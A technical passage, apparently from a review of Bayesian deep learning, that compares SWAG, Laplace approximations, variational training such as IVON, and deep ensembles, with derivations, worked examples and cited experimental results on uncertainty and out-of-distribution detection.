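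Maddox and colleagues use the sandwich formula to connect SWAG to the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian whose covariance comes from the curvature at a trained solution. The sandwich is proportional to $H^{-1}$ if the model is correct, so they describe SWAG as a sample-based Laplace approximation. This argument is weak because, at a constant learning rate, the sandwich describes averages of iterates, while SWAG measures the spread of individual ones. For a single weight, the iterates have the sandwich variance $c/(Nh^2)$ when the learning rate is $2B/(Nh)$. That rate depends on the curvature, so no single rate gives the sandwich variance in every direction. Maddox and colleagues also tried estimating the covariance from averages over batches of iterates, but saw no improvement.

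### The four assumptions in deep networks

The Gaussian stationary distribution depends on four assumptions:

1. The gradient noise is Gaussian. This is plausible because each batch gradient is an average over many examples.
2. The noise covariance $C$ is the same everywhere the iterates go. To compare the result with the posterior, Mandt and colleagues also require noise in every direction.
3. The learning rate is small enough to treat the sequence of jumps as continuous motion.
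4. The loss is quadratic throughout the region the iterates visit, and curves upwards in every direction.

Mandt and colleagues found that the measured covariances agreed closely with the predicted ones on their small regressions. Maddox and colleagues tested parts of the theory on two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a 16-layer VGG network and a 164-layer residual network. The total noise, $\text{tr}(C)$, varied during ordinary training but was almost constant in the late phase from which SWAG takes its iterates. This partly supports the second assumption, since individual entries of $C$ could change while the trace stays constant.

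Maddox and colleagues describe the recommended learning rates as unusable, about ten times too large, and in one example the recommended rate was about 4, where one would normally use 0.1. They suspect the noise is missing from most directions. The formula for $\eta^*$ multiplies by the full number of weights $d$, as though noise reached every direction, and they suggest replacing $d$ with a smaller effective number. If the rest of the theory held, the average ratio of the iterates' variance to the posterior's would be $\eta/\eta^*$, so at a normal rate the SGD iterates would have, on average, at most about a tenth of the posterior variance.

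The fourth assumption fails more clearly. At the end of training, the smallest eigenvalue of the residual network's Hessian was −272 and the largest was 3,580. Each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along one principal direction, so the negative one means that the loss curves downwards in that direction and the network is not at a minimum. There, $(NH)^{-1}$ would give the posterior an impossible negative variance. The factor $1 - \eta h$ also exceeds 1, so under the quadratic model each step would move the weights farther from the stationary point. If the eigenvalues refer to the loss averaged over examples, the largest is also a problem. SGD without momentum is unstable in a quadratic bowl at learning rates above $2/h$, here about 0.0006, so the small-step approximation would not apply at normal learning rates.

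### Later work on noise and stationarity

Much of the research since 2020 concerns how gradient noise relates to curvature, because this relationship determines the shape of the iterates' distribution. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) argue in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that the noise covariance $C$ cannot exactly equal the Hessian $H$ in a trained network. The usual derivation of $C = H$ requires the model's probabilities to match the distribution of the labels. Each training image has one fixed label, so the network would have to give that label a probability of exactly 1, which requires infinitely large weights. Proportionality between $C$ and $H$ is also suspect, because doubling the loss doubles $H$ but quadruples $C$.

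Zhang and colleagues found that the two matrices nevertheless have roughly the same principal directions. Within single fully connected layers, the noise grew approximately as $H^\gamma$, with $\gamma$ between 1 and 2. The exponent was close to 1 for squared-error loss and higher for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. If $C$ is proportional to $H^\gamma$, the equation for the iterates makes $\Sigma$ proportional to $H^{\gamma-1}$. If one direction has 100 times the curvature of another, its posterior variance is 100 times smaller, but the iterates' variance along it is the same for $\gamma = 1$, ten times larger for $\gamma = 1.5$, and 100 times larger for $\gamma = 2$. An exponent above 1 would therefore produce the pattern that Feng and Tu observed. However, the exponents describe individual layers and may not hold for a whole network.

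The theory also treats the errors of successive batches as independent, whereas in standard training they nearly cancel within each epoch. Kühn and Rosenow calculated that this has little effect when the curvature is above

$$h_{\text{cross}} = \frac{3(1-\beta)}{\eta M}$$

where $\beta$ is the momentum coefficient and $M$ the number of batches per epoch. Above this value the iterates spread about equally in every direction, as $C = H$ would imply. Below it, SGD takes longer than an epoch to forget its position, and the cancellation reduces the variance. Kühn and Rosenow's measurements at every step fit both predictions. SWAG usually records the weights at the end of an epoch, just when the errors have cancelled, so it may capture even less of the noise in flat directions.

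The movement SWAG records in the direction of greatest variance may be mostly drift. Feng and Tu found that the weights move steadily in this direction and attributed the drift to the loss. The movement widens the gap between the network's output for the correct class and its outputs for the others, which keeps reducing the cross-entropy, so the weights have no minimum to fluctuate around. The drift that Kühn and Rosenow subtracted occurred despite a penalty on large weights. It was nearly linear over their 20 epochs but less regular over longer periods, and SWAG's runs on CIFAR collected weights for 140 epochs.

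In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about nearly flat directions. They keep the steps of SGD discrete and draw batches independently, so there is no cancellation within epochs. In nearly flat directions the variance grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the recorded spread depends on how long one keeps recording. They also observed this growth in vision and language models. They further show that when the curvature differs between batches, the continuous approximation can give a finite spread while the variance under actual SGD grows exponentially. This happens, for example, with an average curvature of 2, a learning rate of 0.2 and a curvature variance between 16 and 20.

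SGD's iterates differ from posterior samples partly because many weight settings represent the same function. In a network with the common ReLU activation, doubling the weights going into a hidden unit and halving those coming out leaves every output unchanged. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023) proved in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that gradient noise drives SGD towards a particular balance between the two sets of weights. In simple models the iterates end up on a surface with fewer dimensions than the weight space, so their KL divergence from any posterior with a smooth density is infinite. This overstates the effect on predictions, because a Bayesian average loses nothing by omitting rescaled copies of the same function.

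The assumption of Gaussian noise is also in doubt. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) cites evidence that very large gradient errors occur more often than they would under a Gaussian distribution, and that the noise changes with the weights. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) shows that even in a single-layer linear network, the iterates vary equally in all directions only when data are very plentiful.

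### What the SWAG covariance measures

In a deep network, the SWAG covariance describes the spread of the iterates from one run of SGD under particular settings, and is not a direct estimate of the posterior covariance. Under the quadratic model, doubling the batch size at the same learning rate halves the iterates' variance but leaves the posterior unchanged.

The description can still be useful for prediction. Averaging helps if the sampled networks fit the data and make different errors, which is possible even when their distribution has the wrong covariance. Judging by plots of the loss around SWAG's Gaussian, the weights can move a long way in its widest directions without making the fit much worse. Tuning the learning rate on held-out data can correct the Gaussian's overall width, but not its relative widths in different directions. In the example with curvatures 100 and 1, widening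 the Gaussian until its variance is right in the flat direction would make its variance in the steep direction 100 times too large.

Some evidence suggests that the flat directions affect predictions. Kühn and Rosenow removed the components of a trained network's weights along the 5,000 steepest directions, out of about 137,000. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 63% to 44%, and reached the 10% expected from guessing only after they had removed about 7,000. Some of what the network had learned therefore lay in flatter directions, which SGD explores least relative to the posterior. But removing a component is a much larger change than drawing a posterior sample, so the experiment does not measure how much uncertainty SWAG misses in those directions.

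## Gaussians fitted by curvature or by variational training

SWAG's covariance depends on the learning rate and the batch size, which have no effect on the posterior. Two other approaches fit a Gaussian to the posterior more directly. The Laplace approximation takes the covariance from the curvature of the loss at a trained solution. Variational training adjusts the Gaussian's mean and variances to bring it as close to the posterior as its form allows.

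### Covariance from curvature

Let $\mathcal{L}(w)$ be the training loss summed over all examples plus the penalty on large weights. At a minimum $\hat{w}$ the slope is zero, so a second-order expansion leaves only a constant and a quadratic term:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) \approx \mathcal{L}(\hat{w}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-\hat{w})^\top A\,(w-\hat{w}), \qquad A = NH + \tau I$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss over the $N$ training examples, and $\tau$ is the prior precision, the inverse of the prior variance. The posterior density is proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{L}(w)}$, so substituting the expansion into the exponent gives a Gaussian with mean $\hat{w}$ and covariance $\Sigma = A^{-1}$. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) stresses that the approximation is Gaussian because the expansion stops at the quadratic term, and that the real posterior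 may look quite different.

With $N = 1000$ and $\tau = 10$, a direction of curvature 2 has variance 1/2010, or about 0.0005, while a flat direction keeps the prior variance of 0.1. This gives the Laplace approximation an advantage over SWAG when a pixel is black in every training image. The weights attached to that pixel have zero curvature, so the Laplace approximation keeps their prior variance, whereas SWAG probably gives them very little variance.

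The exact Hessian is rarely usable. It can have negative eigenvalues, as in the residual network that Maddox and colleagues measured. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, describe the usual substitute, the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix:

$$NH \approx G = \sum_{n=1}^{N} J(x_n)^\top \Lambda_n\, J(x_n)$$

The matrix $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the network's logits (the raw scores it converts into probabilities) with respect to its weights. $\Lambda_n$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to those logits. $G$ leaves out the curvature of the network function and has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses.

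$G$ is still far too large to store. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of $G$ alone has $10^{12}$ entries. The Kronecker-factored version uses the fact that the gradient for one example is the product of the layer's input $a$ and the gradient $g$ at its output. It averages $aa^\top$ and $gg^\top$ separately and approximates the block by the Kronecker product of the two averages, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. This means storing only two matrices with a million entries each. The approximation keeps correlations between weights in the same layer but drops those between layers.

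Last-layer Laplace is simpler still because it fixes the earlier layers at their trained values and fits the Gaussian only to the weights that turn the final features into logits. With 512 features and ten classes, there are 5,130 of these weights, few enough to use a full covariance matrix. Daxberger and colleagues compared many versions of Laplace on small image datasets and found that diagonal covariances did significantly worse than Kronecker-factored ones. For networks that were already trained, applying Laplace to only the last layer usually worked better than applying it to all layers.

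The prior precision strongly affects the result, and practitioners often choose it again after training. They can use held-out data, or maximise an estimate of the marginal likelihood $p(\mathcal{D})$, the denominator of Bayes' rule. For $d$ weights, the Laplace approximation gives

$$\log p(\mathcal{D}) \approx \log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\hat{w}) - \frac{\tau}{2}\lVert\hat{w}\rVert^2 + \frac{d}{2}\log\tau - \frac{1}{2}\log|A|$$

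This needs only the training data. Daxberger and colleagues' library automates these choices for PyTorch, and *laplax* (2025) provides Laplace approximations for JAX, another framework.

### Linearised prediction

Predicting with sampled networks, as SWAG does, can fail badly for Laplace approximations over all layers. In *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 44,000 weights on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Averaging the predictions of networks sampled from the approximation gave an accuracy of 14.6%, where guessing would give about 10%.

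Linearised prediction replaces the network by its tangent at the trained weights:

$$f(x, w) \approx f(x, \hat{w}) + J(x)(w - \hat{w})$$

The logits are now linear in the weights, so a Gaussian over weights gives a Gaussian over logits, with mean $f(x,\hat{w})$ and covariance $J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top$. In the MNIST experiment, linearising raised accuracy from 14.6% to 92.6% with the same Gaussian over weights. One justification is that the linearised model is consistent with $G$, which is its exact curvature but only approximates the curvature of the real model. In last-layer Laplace, the logits are already linear in the uncertain weights, so the linearisation is exact.

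With two classes there is one logit, and if its variance is $v(x)$, the average probability is approximately

$$p(y=1\mid x,\mathcal{D}) \approx \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{f(x,\hat{w})}{\sqrt{1+\pi v(x)/8}}\right), \qquad \operatorname{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 3 means a probability of 0.95. If its variance is 8, the formula divides the logit by 2.04 and the probability drops to 0.81. The formula never changes the logit's sign, so it changes the network's confidence but not the class it chooses for any input.

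### Variational training

Variational training searches for the Gaussian $q$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{F}(q) = N\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\bigl[\bar{\ell}(w)\bigr] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average training loss and $p$ the prior. The first term favours Gaussians whose samples fit the data, and the second keeps $q$ close to the prior. $\mathcal{F}(q)$ differs from the KL divergence between $q$ and the posterior only by $\log p(\mathcal{D})$, which does not depend on $q$, so minimising one also minimises the other.

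Most implementations use a mean-field Gaussian, which treats all weights as independent and stores a mean and a variance for each, twice as many numbers as an ordinary network. Assuming independence makes the Gaussian too narrow. Suppose two weights each have posterior variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so that the posterior is a narrow ridge. The objective heavily penalises samples that fall off the ridge, and a Gaussian with independent weights can avoid this only by shrinking in both directions. The best variance for each weight is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, a tenth of the true variance of 1.9 along the ridge.

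A Laplace approximation that keeps only the diagonal of $A$ also gives a variance of 0.19 in this example. If its iterates were posterior samples, SWAG-Diagonal would give a variance of 1, which is ten times the true variance across the ridge and about half the true variance along it.

Early variational methods adjusted the means and variances by ordinary gradient descent and didn't scale to large networks. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, introduced an optimiser called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton) that does. At each step it draws weights $w$ from the current Gaussian, with mean $m$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, and computes the batch gradient $g$ there. It then estimates the curvature for each weight as

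$$\hat{h} = g\,\frac{w - m}{\sigma^2}$$

To see why this works, take a quadratic loss with slope $b$ and curvature $h$ at $m$. The gradient at $w$ is $b + h(w-m)$. Multiplying by $(w-m)/\sigma^2$ and averaging over draws removes the term in $b$ and leaves $h$. IVON keeps running averages $\bar{g}$ and $h$ of the two quantities, with a correction that keeps the variances positive, and updates

$$m \leftarrow m - \alpha\,\frac{\bar{g} + \delta m}{h + \delta}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(h+\delta)}}$$

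where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ the strength of the penalty on large weights. The variance is therefore $1/(Nh + N\delta)$, the diagonal Laplace formula with prior precision $N\delta$. The difference is that IVON averages the curvature over the region the Gaussian covers, while Laplace measures it at one point.

These steps resemble those of Adam, the standard optimiser for large networks, which also divides each weight's gradient by a running scale. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) attributes the resemblance to natural gradients, which measure a step's size by how much it changes the distribution.

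Shen and colleagues trained a 773-million-weight GPT-2 language model from scratch with almost the same amount of computation as AdamW, a common variant of Adam, needs. The model's perplexity on held-out text (the exponential of the NLL per token) was 12.6, against 13.0 with AdamW. Averaging over samples improved predictions further, but only with more than about eight of them.

It is less clear how much the narrowness of mean-field Gaussians matters in practice. In Daxberger and colleagues' tests with CIFAR-10, an older mean-field method detected unfamiliar images less well than an ordinary network, with an average AUROC of 0.887 compared with 0.921. IVON did better in Shen and colleagues' tests, which used a small residual network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The AUROC was 0.867 for ordinary SGD, 0.889 for SWAG and 0.892 for IVON. The gap between SWAG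 and IVON is well within the variation between runs, so IVON's missing correlations did no visible harm there.

Shen and colleagues found that IVON works poorly with batch normalisation. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026) reports that IVON diverged in 14 of 20 runs on a network with 83 weights, even after an extensive search for good settings. The network is tiny and the paper proposes a rival method, but the result suggests that IVON's success on large models does not guarantee stability everywhere. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) applies IVON to the adapter weights of language models, and *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) uses it to vary a language model's behaviour during reinforcement learning.

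In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) restore some correlations without storing a covariance matrix. They write each $m \times n$ weight matrix as $W = AB^\top$, where $A$ and $B$ have only $r$ columns, and train a mean-field Gaussian over the entries of $A$ and $B$. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and $r = 15$, this takes 60,000 numbers, compared with two million for a mean-field Gaussian over $W$ itself. Weights that share a factor now vary together. For example, with $r = 1$, the weights $A_1B_1$ and $A_1B_2$ have covariance $\operatorname{Var}(A_1)\,\mathbb{E}[B_1]\,\mathbb{E}[B_2]$.

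The drawback is that the approximation can only sample matrices of rank at most $r$. Toure and Stephens prove that the best matrix of rank $r$ loses little accuracy if the discarded singular values, which measure the strength of the omitted directions, are small. In their experiments the method detected unfamiliar inputs substantially better than an ordinary mean-field Gaussian. It used up to 33 times fewer parameters than an ensemble of five networks, although the ensemble sometimes had better likelihoods on familiar data.

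### Confidence far from the training data

The best theoretical case for a single Gaussian concerns networks with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative signals by zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that if one multiplies almost any input $x$ by a growing factor $s$, an ordinary ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 1. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that a Gaussian over the weights prevents this for classifiers with two classes. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ over all weights, and the approximate average probability given above, they showed that

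$$\lim_{s\to\infty} \text{confidence}(s x) \le \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\lVert u\rVert}{s_{\min}(J_u)\,\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)/8}}\right)$$

Here $u$ is the slope of the logit with respect to the input far out along the ray, $J_u$ is the Jacobian of $u$ with respect to the weights, and $s_{\min}(J_u)$ is its smallest singular value. $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest variance of the Gaussian in any direction. If only the last layer is uncertain, the bound is $\operatorname{sigmoid}\bigl(\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)/8}\bigr)$, where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of that layer's weights.

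The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces. Far enough along a ray, the input stays in one piece, where the logit grows in proportion to $s$. Its standard deviation also grows in proportion to $s$, because the uncertain weights multiply the growing input. If the logit is $2s$ and its variance $s^2$, the averaged prediction uses

$$\frac{2s}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi/8}} \approx 3.19$$

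so the confidence levels off at 0.96, while that of the ordinary network goes to 1.

The theorem applies to any Gaussian, including SWAG's, whether or not it resembles the posterior. But the bound is useful only if the smallest variance is large enough. If SWAG gives some weights almost no variance, the bound is close to 1 and rules out nothing.

More importantly, the theorem limits confidence but does not guarantee that it is lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. In the example, the averaged confidence is 0.84 at $s = 1$ and 0.96 at $s = 10$, so it is still higher for the input farther from the data. Kristiadi and colleagues' proof shows that, in general, the confidence of a network without bias terms rises towards its limit as $s$ grows.

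The limit also describes inputs that do not occur as images, because pixels have a fixed range. A photograph of a house number is unfamiliar to a classifier trained on animals and vehicles, but its pixels have ordinary brightness and its features may be of ordinary size. If the earlier layers give it the same features as a photograph of a truck, last-layer Laplace assigns both images the same uncertainty.

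Kristiadi and colleagues' experiments show the difference. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and measured how well its confidence separated the test images from other inputs, including photographs of scenes from the LSUN collection and noise images made of random pixels multiplied by 2,000.

| Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC, ordinary network | AUROC, last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled noise | 0.109 | 1.000 |
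| House numbers | 0.958 | 0.964 |
| LSUN scenes | 0.919 | 0.927 |

The gain was very large for scaled noise and under 0.01 for real photographs. The result for noise also depended on the Gaussian used. On MNIST, last-layer Laplace left the confidence on scaled noise at 99.9% and the AUROC at 0.096, while a Kronecker-factored Gaussian over all layers reached an AUROC of 0.973. Kristiadi and colleagues had also chosen the prior variance partly to produce low confidence on unscaled noise, which should help in this test.

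A Gaussian approximation can lower a network's confidence on unfamiliar images without making it much better at detecting them. In Daxberger and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, their default last-layer Laplace reduced average confidence on unfamiliar images from 76.1% to 69.0%, but the AUROC only rose from 0.921 to 0.922. The images the network was least confident about stayed mostly the same.

### Equivalent weights with different Gaussians

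A more basic objection is that the Gaussian depends on how the weights happen to represent a function. Roy and colleagues use a network with two weights, $f(x) = w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 x)$. For positive $x$ and $w_2$ its output is $w_1w_2x$, so the weights (1, 1) and (0.25, 4) give the same function. The curvature differs, however. Let $\kappa$ be the sum of the squared inputs divided by the noise variance, and suppose that $\kappa = \tau = 1$. The linearised variance of the slope $w_1w_2$ is then

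$$\frac{w_1^2 + w_2^2}{\tau + \kappa(w_1^2 + w_2^2)}$$

which is 0.67 at the first setting and 0.94 at the second. The exact posterior does not have this problem, because it covers all equivalent settings and does not depend on which one training reached.

The same network shows why sampling from a Laplace Gaussian can fail. At (1, 1), raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the slope unchanged to first order. The curvature in this direction is zero, so the Gaussian keeps the full prior variance of 1 there, however much data there is. A typical sample one unit away is (1.71, 0.29), where the network's slope is 0.5 but the linearised network's slope is still 1. In large networks with far more weights than data, most directions have zero curvature, and the small errors add up. Roy and colleagues found that sampling failed less severely when they added training data,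 which reduced the number of such directions.

Their remedy, Laplace diffusion, replaces the single Gaussian draw with many small random steps. After each step it recomputes the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ and moves only in directions that change the training predictions, so the path can bend with the surface of equivalent weights. Linearised Laplace corresponds to taking one large step. On MNIST, diffusion raised accuracy from 92.6% with linearised Laplace to 98.7%, and the AUROC for pictures of clothing from 0.758 to 0.909. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for house numbers rose only from 0.854 to 0.862. Both networks were small, and all methods shared one prior precision, which may not have suited them equally well.

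Laplace diffusion takes longer than a single draw, and Roy and colleagues warn that diagonal or block-diagonal versions of $G$ break the invariance. Diffusion also lacks the Laplace approximation's advantage in the black-pixel example. The weights attached to that pixel never affect the training predictions, so diffusion does not move them, and its samples will not give different predictions for an image in which the pixel is bright.

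Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, address the narrower problem that the prior precision selected by maximising the estimated marginal likelihood depends on how the weights are scaled. In the two-weight example with $\kappa = 1$, the selected precision is 0.41 at (1, 1) and 0.06 at (0.25, 4), because $\lVert\hat{w}\rVert^2$ and $|A|$ both change under rescaling. Pal and Rai rescale every hidden unit to a standard balance between its incoming and outgoing weights before fitting the Gaussian. They prove that the selected precision and the linearised predictions then no longer depend on the original scaling. Unlike diffusion, this method works with Kronecker factors, but it does not handle other weight changes that leave the training predictions unchanged.

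The usual penalty on large weights removes part of the ambiguity during training. The penalty is smallest at (1, 1), so an exact minimum of the penalised loss would fix the scale of each hidden unit. In practice, training may stop before reaching such a minimum, and if the prior precision is changed afterwards, the Gaussian no longer matches the penalty used in training.

### Requirements, cost and coverage

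Daxberger and colleagues describe Laplace, mean-field and SWAG Gaussians as local approximations that cover a single mode, although one can place a Laplace Gaussian around each of several solutions. The methods differ more in their requirements and in which weights they treat as uncertain.

| Method | Requirements | Main cost | Uncertainty covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | Late phase of SGD at a constant learning rate | About 20 stored deviations; 30 passes per prediction | All weights, with correlations in a few directions |
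| Kronecker-factored Laplace | Trained network and training data | Two matrices per layer; samples or derivatives for each prediction | All weights, with correlations within layers |
| Last-layer Laplace | Trained network and training data | Very little beyond an ordinary prediction | Last layer only |
| Laplace diffusion | Trained network and the unfactored matrix $G$ | Repeated curvature calculations for each sample | Directions that change training predictions |
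| IVON | Training or fine-tuning with a special optimiser | Close to Adam in training; one pass per sample | All weights, treated as independent |
| Low-rank variational | Training from scratch with factored layers | Few parameters; one pass per sample | Matrices of limited rank, with correlated weights |

Prediction times differ widely. Kristiadi and colleagues took 1.2 seconds to classify their CIFAR-10 test images with an ordinary network, 1.7 seconds with last-layer Laplace, and 151 seconds with 20 samples from a Kronecker-factored Gaussian. Daxberger and colleagues found that SWAG took more than ten times as long as an ordinary network to make predictions. They also reported that it took almost twice as long to train, because they included the passes that update batch normalisation.

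The additional computation can improve predictions. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* ranked five methods by the likelihood of held-out data, using single networks for images, text and molecules. SWAG had an average rank of 1.4, last-layer Laplace 3.1 and the ordinary network 4.6. Reshaping the last-layer Gaussian with a learned transformation improved its rank to 2.4, which suggests that the Gaussian shape was partly responsible for last-layer Laplace's weaker predictions.

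## The case for averaging over several separately trained solutions

A Gaussian with a better shape still covers only one mode. Supporters of deep ensembles expect separately trained networks to disagree on unfamiliar inputs much more than samples from one Gaussian do. If so, a single Gaussian misses most of the epistemic uncertainty on these inputs, where an estimate of it is needed.

### Deep ensembles

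Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the method as a simpler substitute for Bayesian approximations. It trains $M$ networks of the same architecture on the whole training set, each with its own random initial weights and its own shuffling of the examples, and averages their probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \hat{w}_m)$$

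Here $\hat{w}_m$ is the solution that run $m$ reaches. The recommended number of runs is five. This multiplies the computation for training and prediction by five, but the runs are independent, so they can take place in parallel.

Older ensemble methods often train each member on a random resample of the data. A resample of $N$ examples drawn with replacement from a set of $N$ contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their ensembles worse. Random initialization and shuffling already produced enough variety, because the loss of a neural network has many minima.

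On ImageNet, one network had an error rate of 22.2% and an NLL of 0.959. Averaging five networks lowered these to 19.1% and 0.809, and averaging ten lowered them to 18.7% and 0.789, so most of the gain came from the first few. The researchers also trained networks on handwritten digits and showed them letters. The entropy of the averaged prediction rose as more networks were added, and it rose much faster than with Monte Carlo dropout, which creates samples by randomly switching off units in one network. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

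### Estimating the integral

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian, but Wilson and Izmailov argue that it approximates the Bayesian average well, often better than methods labelled Bayesian. They reason that the approximation is meant to give an accurate value for the integral over weights, and that faithful samples from the posterior are only one way to get it. If two weight settings both fit the data but compute nearly the same function, the second adds almost nothing to the average. With a limited number of networks, it is better to choose ones that fit well and predict differently, and Wilson and Izmailov expect to find these in different modes.

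One objection is that Bayesian averaging and ensembling rest on different assumptions. Bayesian averaging assumes that one setting of the weights is correct and averages only because the data have not yet identified it. Some ensemble methods instead combine models to build a richer one, and keep doing so however much data arrives. Wilson and Izmailov reply that a deep ensemble only retrains one architecture on the same data, so its members should converge on a single explanation as the data increase, as the posterior would.

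They tested the argument on a regression problem with one input variable, small enough to compute the Bayesian average almost exactly. The network had three hidden layers of ten units, and the 120 training points lay in separate clusters along a line. They used 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to compute a reference for the average. Between the clusters, where the data barely constrain the function, the reference predictions spread out. The predictions of an ensemble of 50 networks spread out in a similar way, but a mean-field variational Gaussian was extremely overconfident there. The ensemble's distance from the reference fell quickly as networks were added, while drawing more samples from the Gaussian barely reduced its distance.

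This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having one mode. A mean-field Gaussian is too narrow even within its own mode, so a Gaussian with correlations might have done better. The reference chains also started from separately trained networks, which could have favoured the ensemble. That is probably a minor problem, since Izmailov and colleagues found that different chains gave very similar predictions on another synthetic regression.

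Izmailov and colleagues made the comparison on a larger scale, with a residual network on CIFAR-10. They measured how often each method chose the same label as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They also measured the total variation distance between each method's predictions and those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in class probability, and averaged it over the test images.

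| Method | Same label as reference | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| Mean-field variational Gaussian | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, one chain | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| One reference chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 |

The ensemble came closer to the reference than the variational Gaussian did. But Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to SGD so that it samples approximately from the posterior, did equally well from a single start. The result supports covering more of the posterior than a narrow Gaussian does, but it doesn't show that this requires separate starts.

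An ensemble is not a sample from the posterior either. Its members all sit near minima, and each counts equally, whatever the posterior probability of its mode. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) notes that even an infinitely large ensemble would not converge to the true posterior. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, explain the difference using an objective like that of variational training, but with $q$ free to be any distribution over weights. Minimising the expected loss plus the KL divergence from the prior gives the posterior, while deep ensembles correspond to dropping the KL term. Without that term, any division of probability between two equally good minima is optimal, so the objective does not determine how much each should count. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025)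 interprets ensembles more favourably, as performing Bayesian inference with a prior learned from the data.

### Spread within modes and between modes

The reason for expecting more from several modes can be written as an identity. Suppose the posterior consists of $K$ modes with probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$. For a fixed input, let $f(w)$ be the probability that the network with weights $w$ gives to one class, and let $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ be its mean and variance within mode $k$. The overall mean is $\mu = \sum_k \pi_k \mu_k$. The mean of $f^2$ within mode $k$ is $\sigma_k^2 + \mu_k^2$, so

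$$\operatorname{Var}(f) = \sum_k \pi_k(\sigma_k^2 + \mu_k^2) - \mu^2 = \underbrace{\sum_k \pi_k \sigma_k^2}_{\text{within modes}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \pi_k (\mu_k - \mu)^2}_{\text{between modes}}$$

This is the law of total variance. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses the same formula to combine several approximate posteriors. Even if a Gaussian around one solution matches the posterior perfectly within its mode, it recovers only $\sigma_k^2$ for that mode and misses the between-mode term.

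A hypothetical two-class classifier has three equally probable modes. For an unfamiliar image, the mean probability of the first class is 0.95, 0.50 and 0.10 in the three modes, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each. For a familiar image, the means are 0.97, 0.96 and 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.01 within each mode.

| | Unfamiliar image | Familiar image |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the modes | 0.517 | 0.970 |
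| Variance within modes | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| Variance between modes | 0.1206 | 0.00007 |

On the unfamiliar image, 98% of the variance lies between the modes. The true standard deviation is 0.35, and a single Gaussian reports 0.05.

The same two terms show why a second sample from the same mode adds little. Write $W$ for the variance within modes and $B$ for the variance between them. If each training run reaches a mode with that mode's posterior probability, and one averages $S$ samples from each of $M$ runs, the estimate has a variance around the true average of

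$$\frac{B}{M} + \frac{W}{MS}$$

One network has a typical error of $\sqrt{0.1231} = 0.351$ on the unfamiliar image. Averaging thirty samples from a Gaussian around it, the number Maddox and colleagues used for SWAG, reduces the error only to 0.347, because it shrinks only the second term. Averaging five separately trained networks reduces the error to 0.157. The calculation somewhat favors ensembles, since training isn't guaranteed to find modes in proportion to their posterior probability.

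On the familiar image, the Gaussian's prediction is between 0.96 and 0.98 whichever mode it covers, within 0.01 of the full average. If about 97% of such predictions are correct, the single Gaussian is almost as well calibrated as the average over all modes. Measuring ECE on familiar data would therefore not reveal that the between-mode term is missing.

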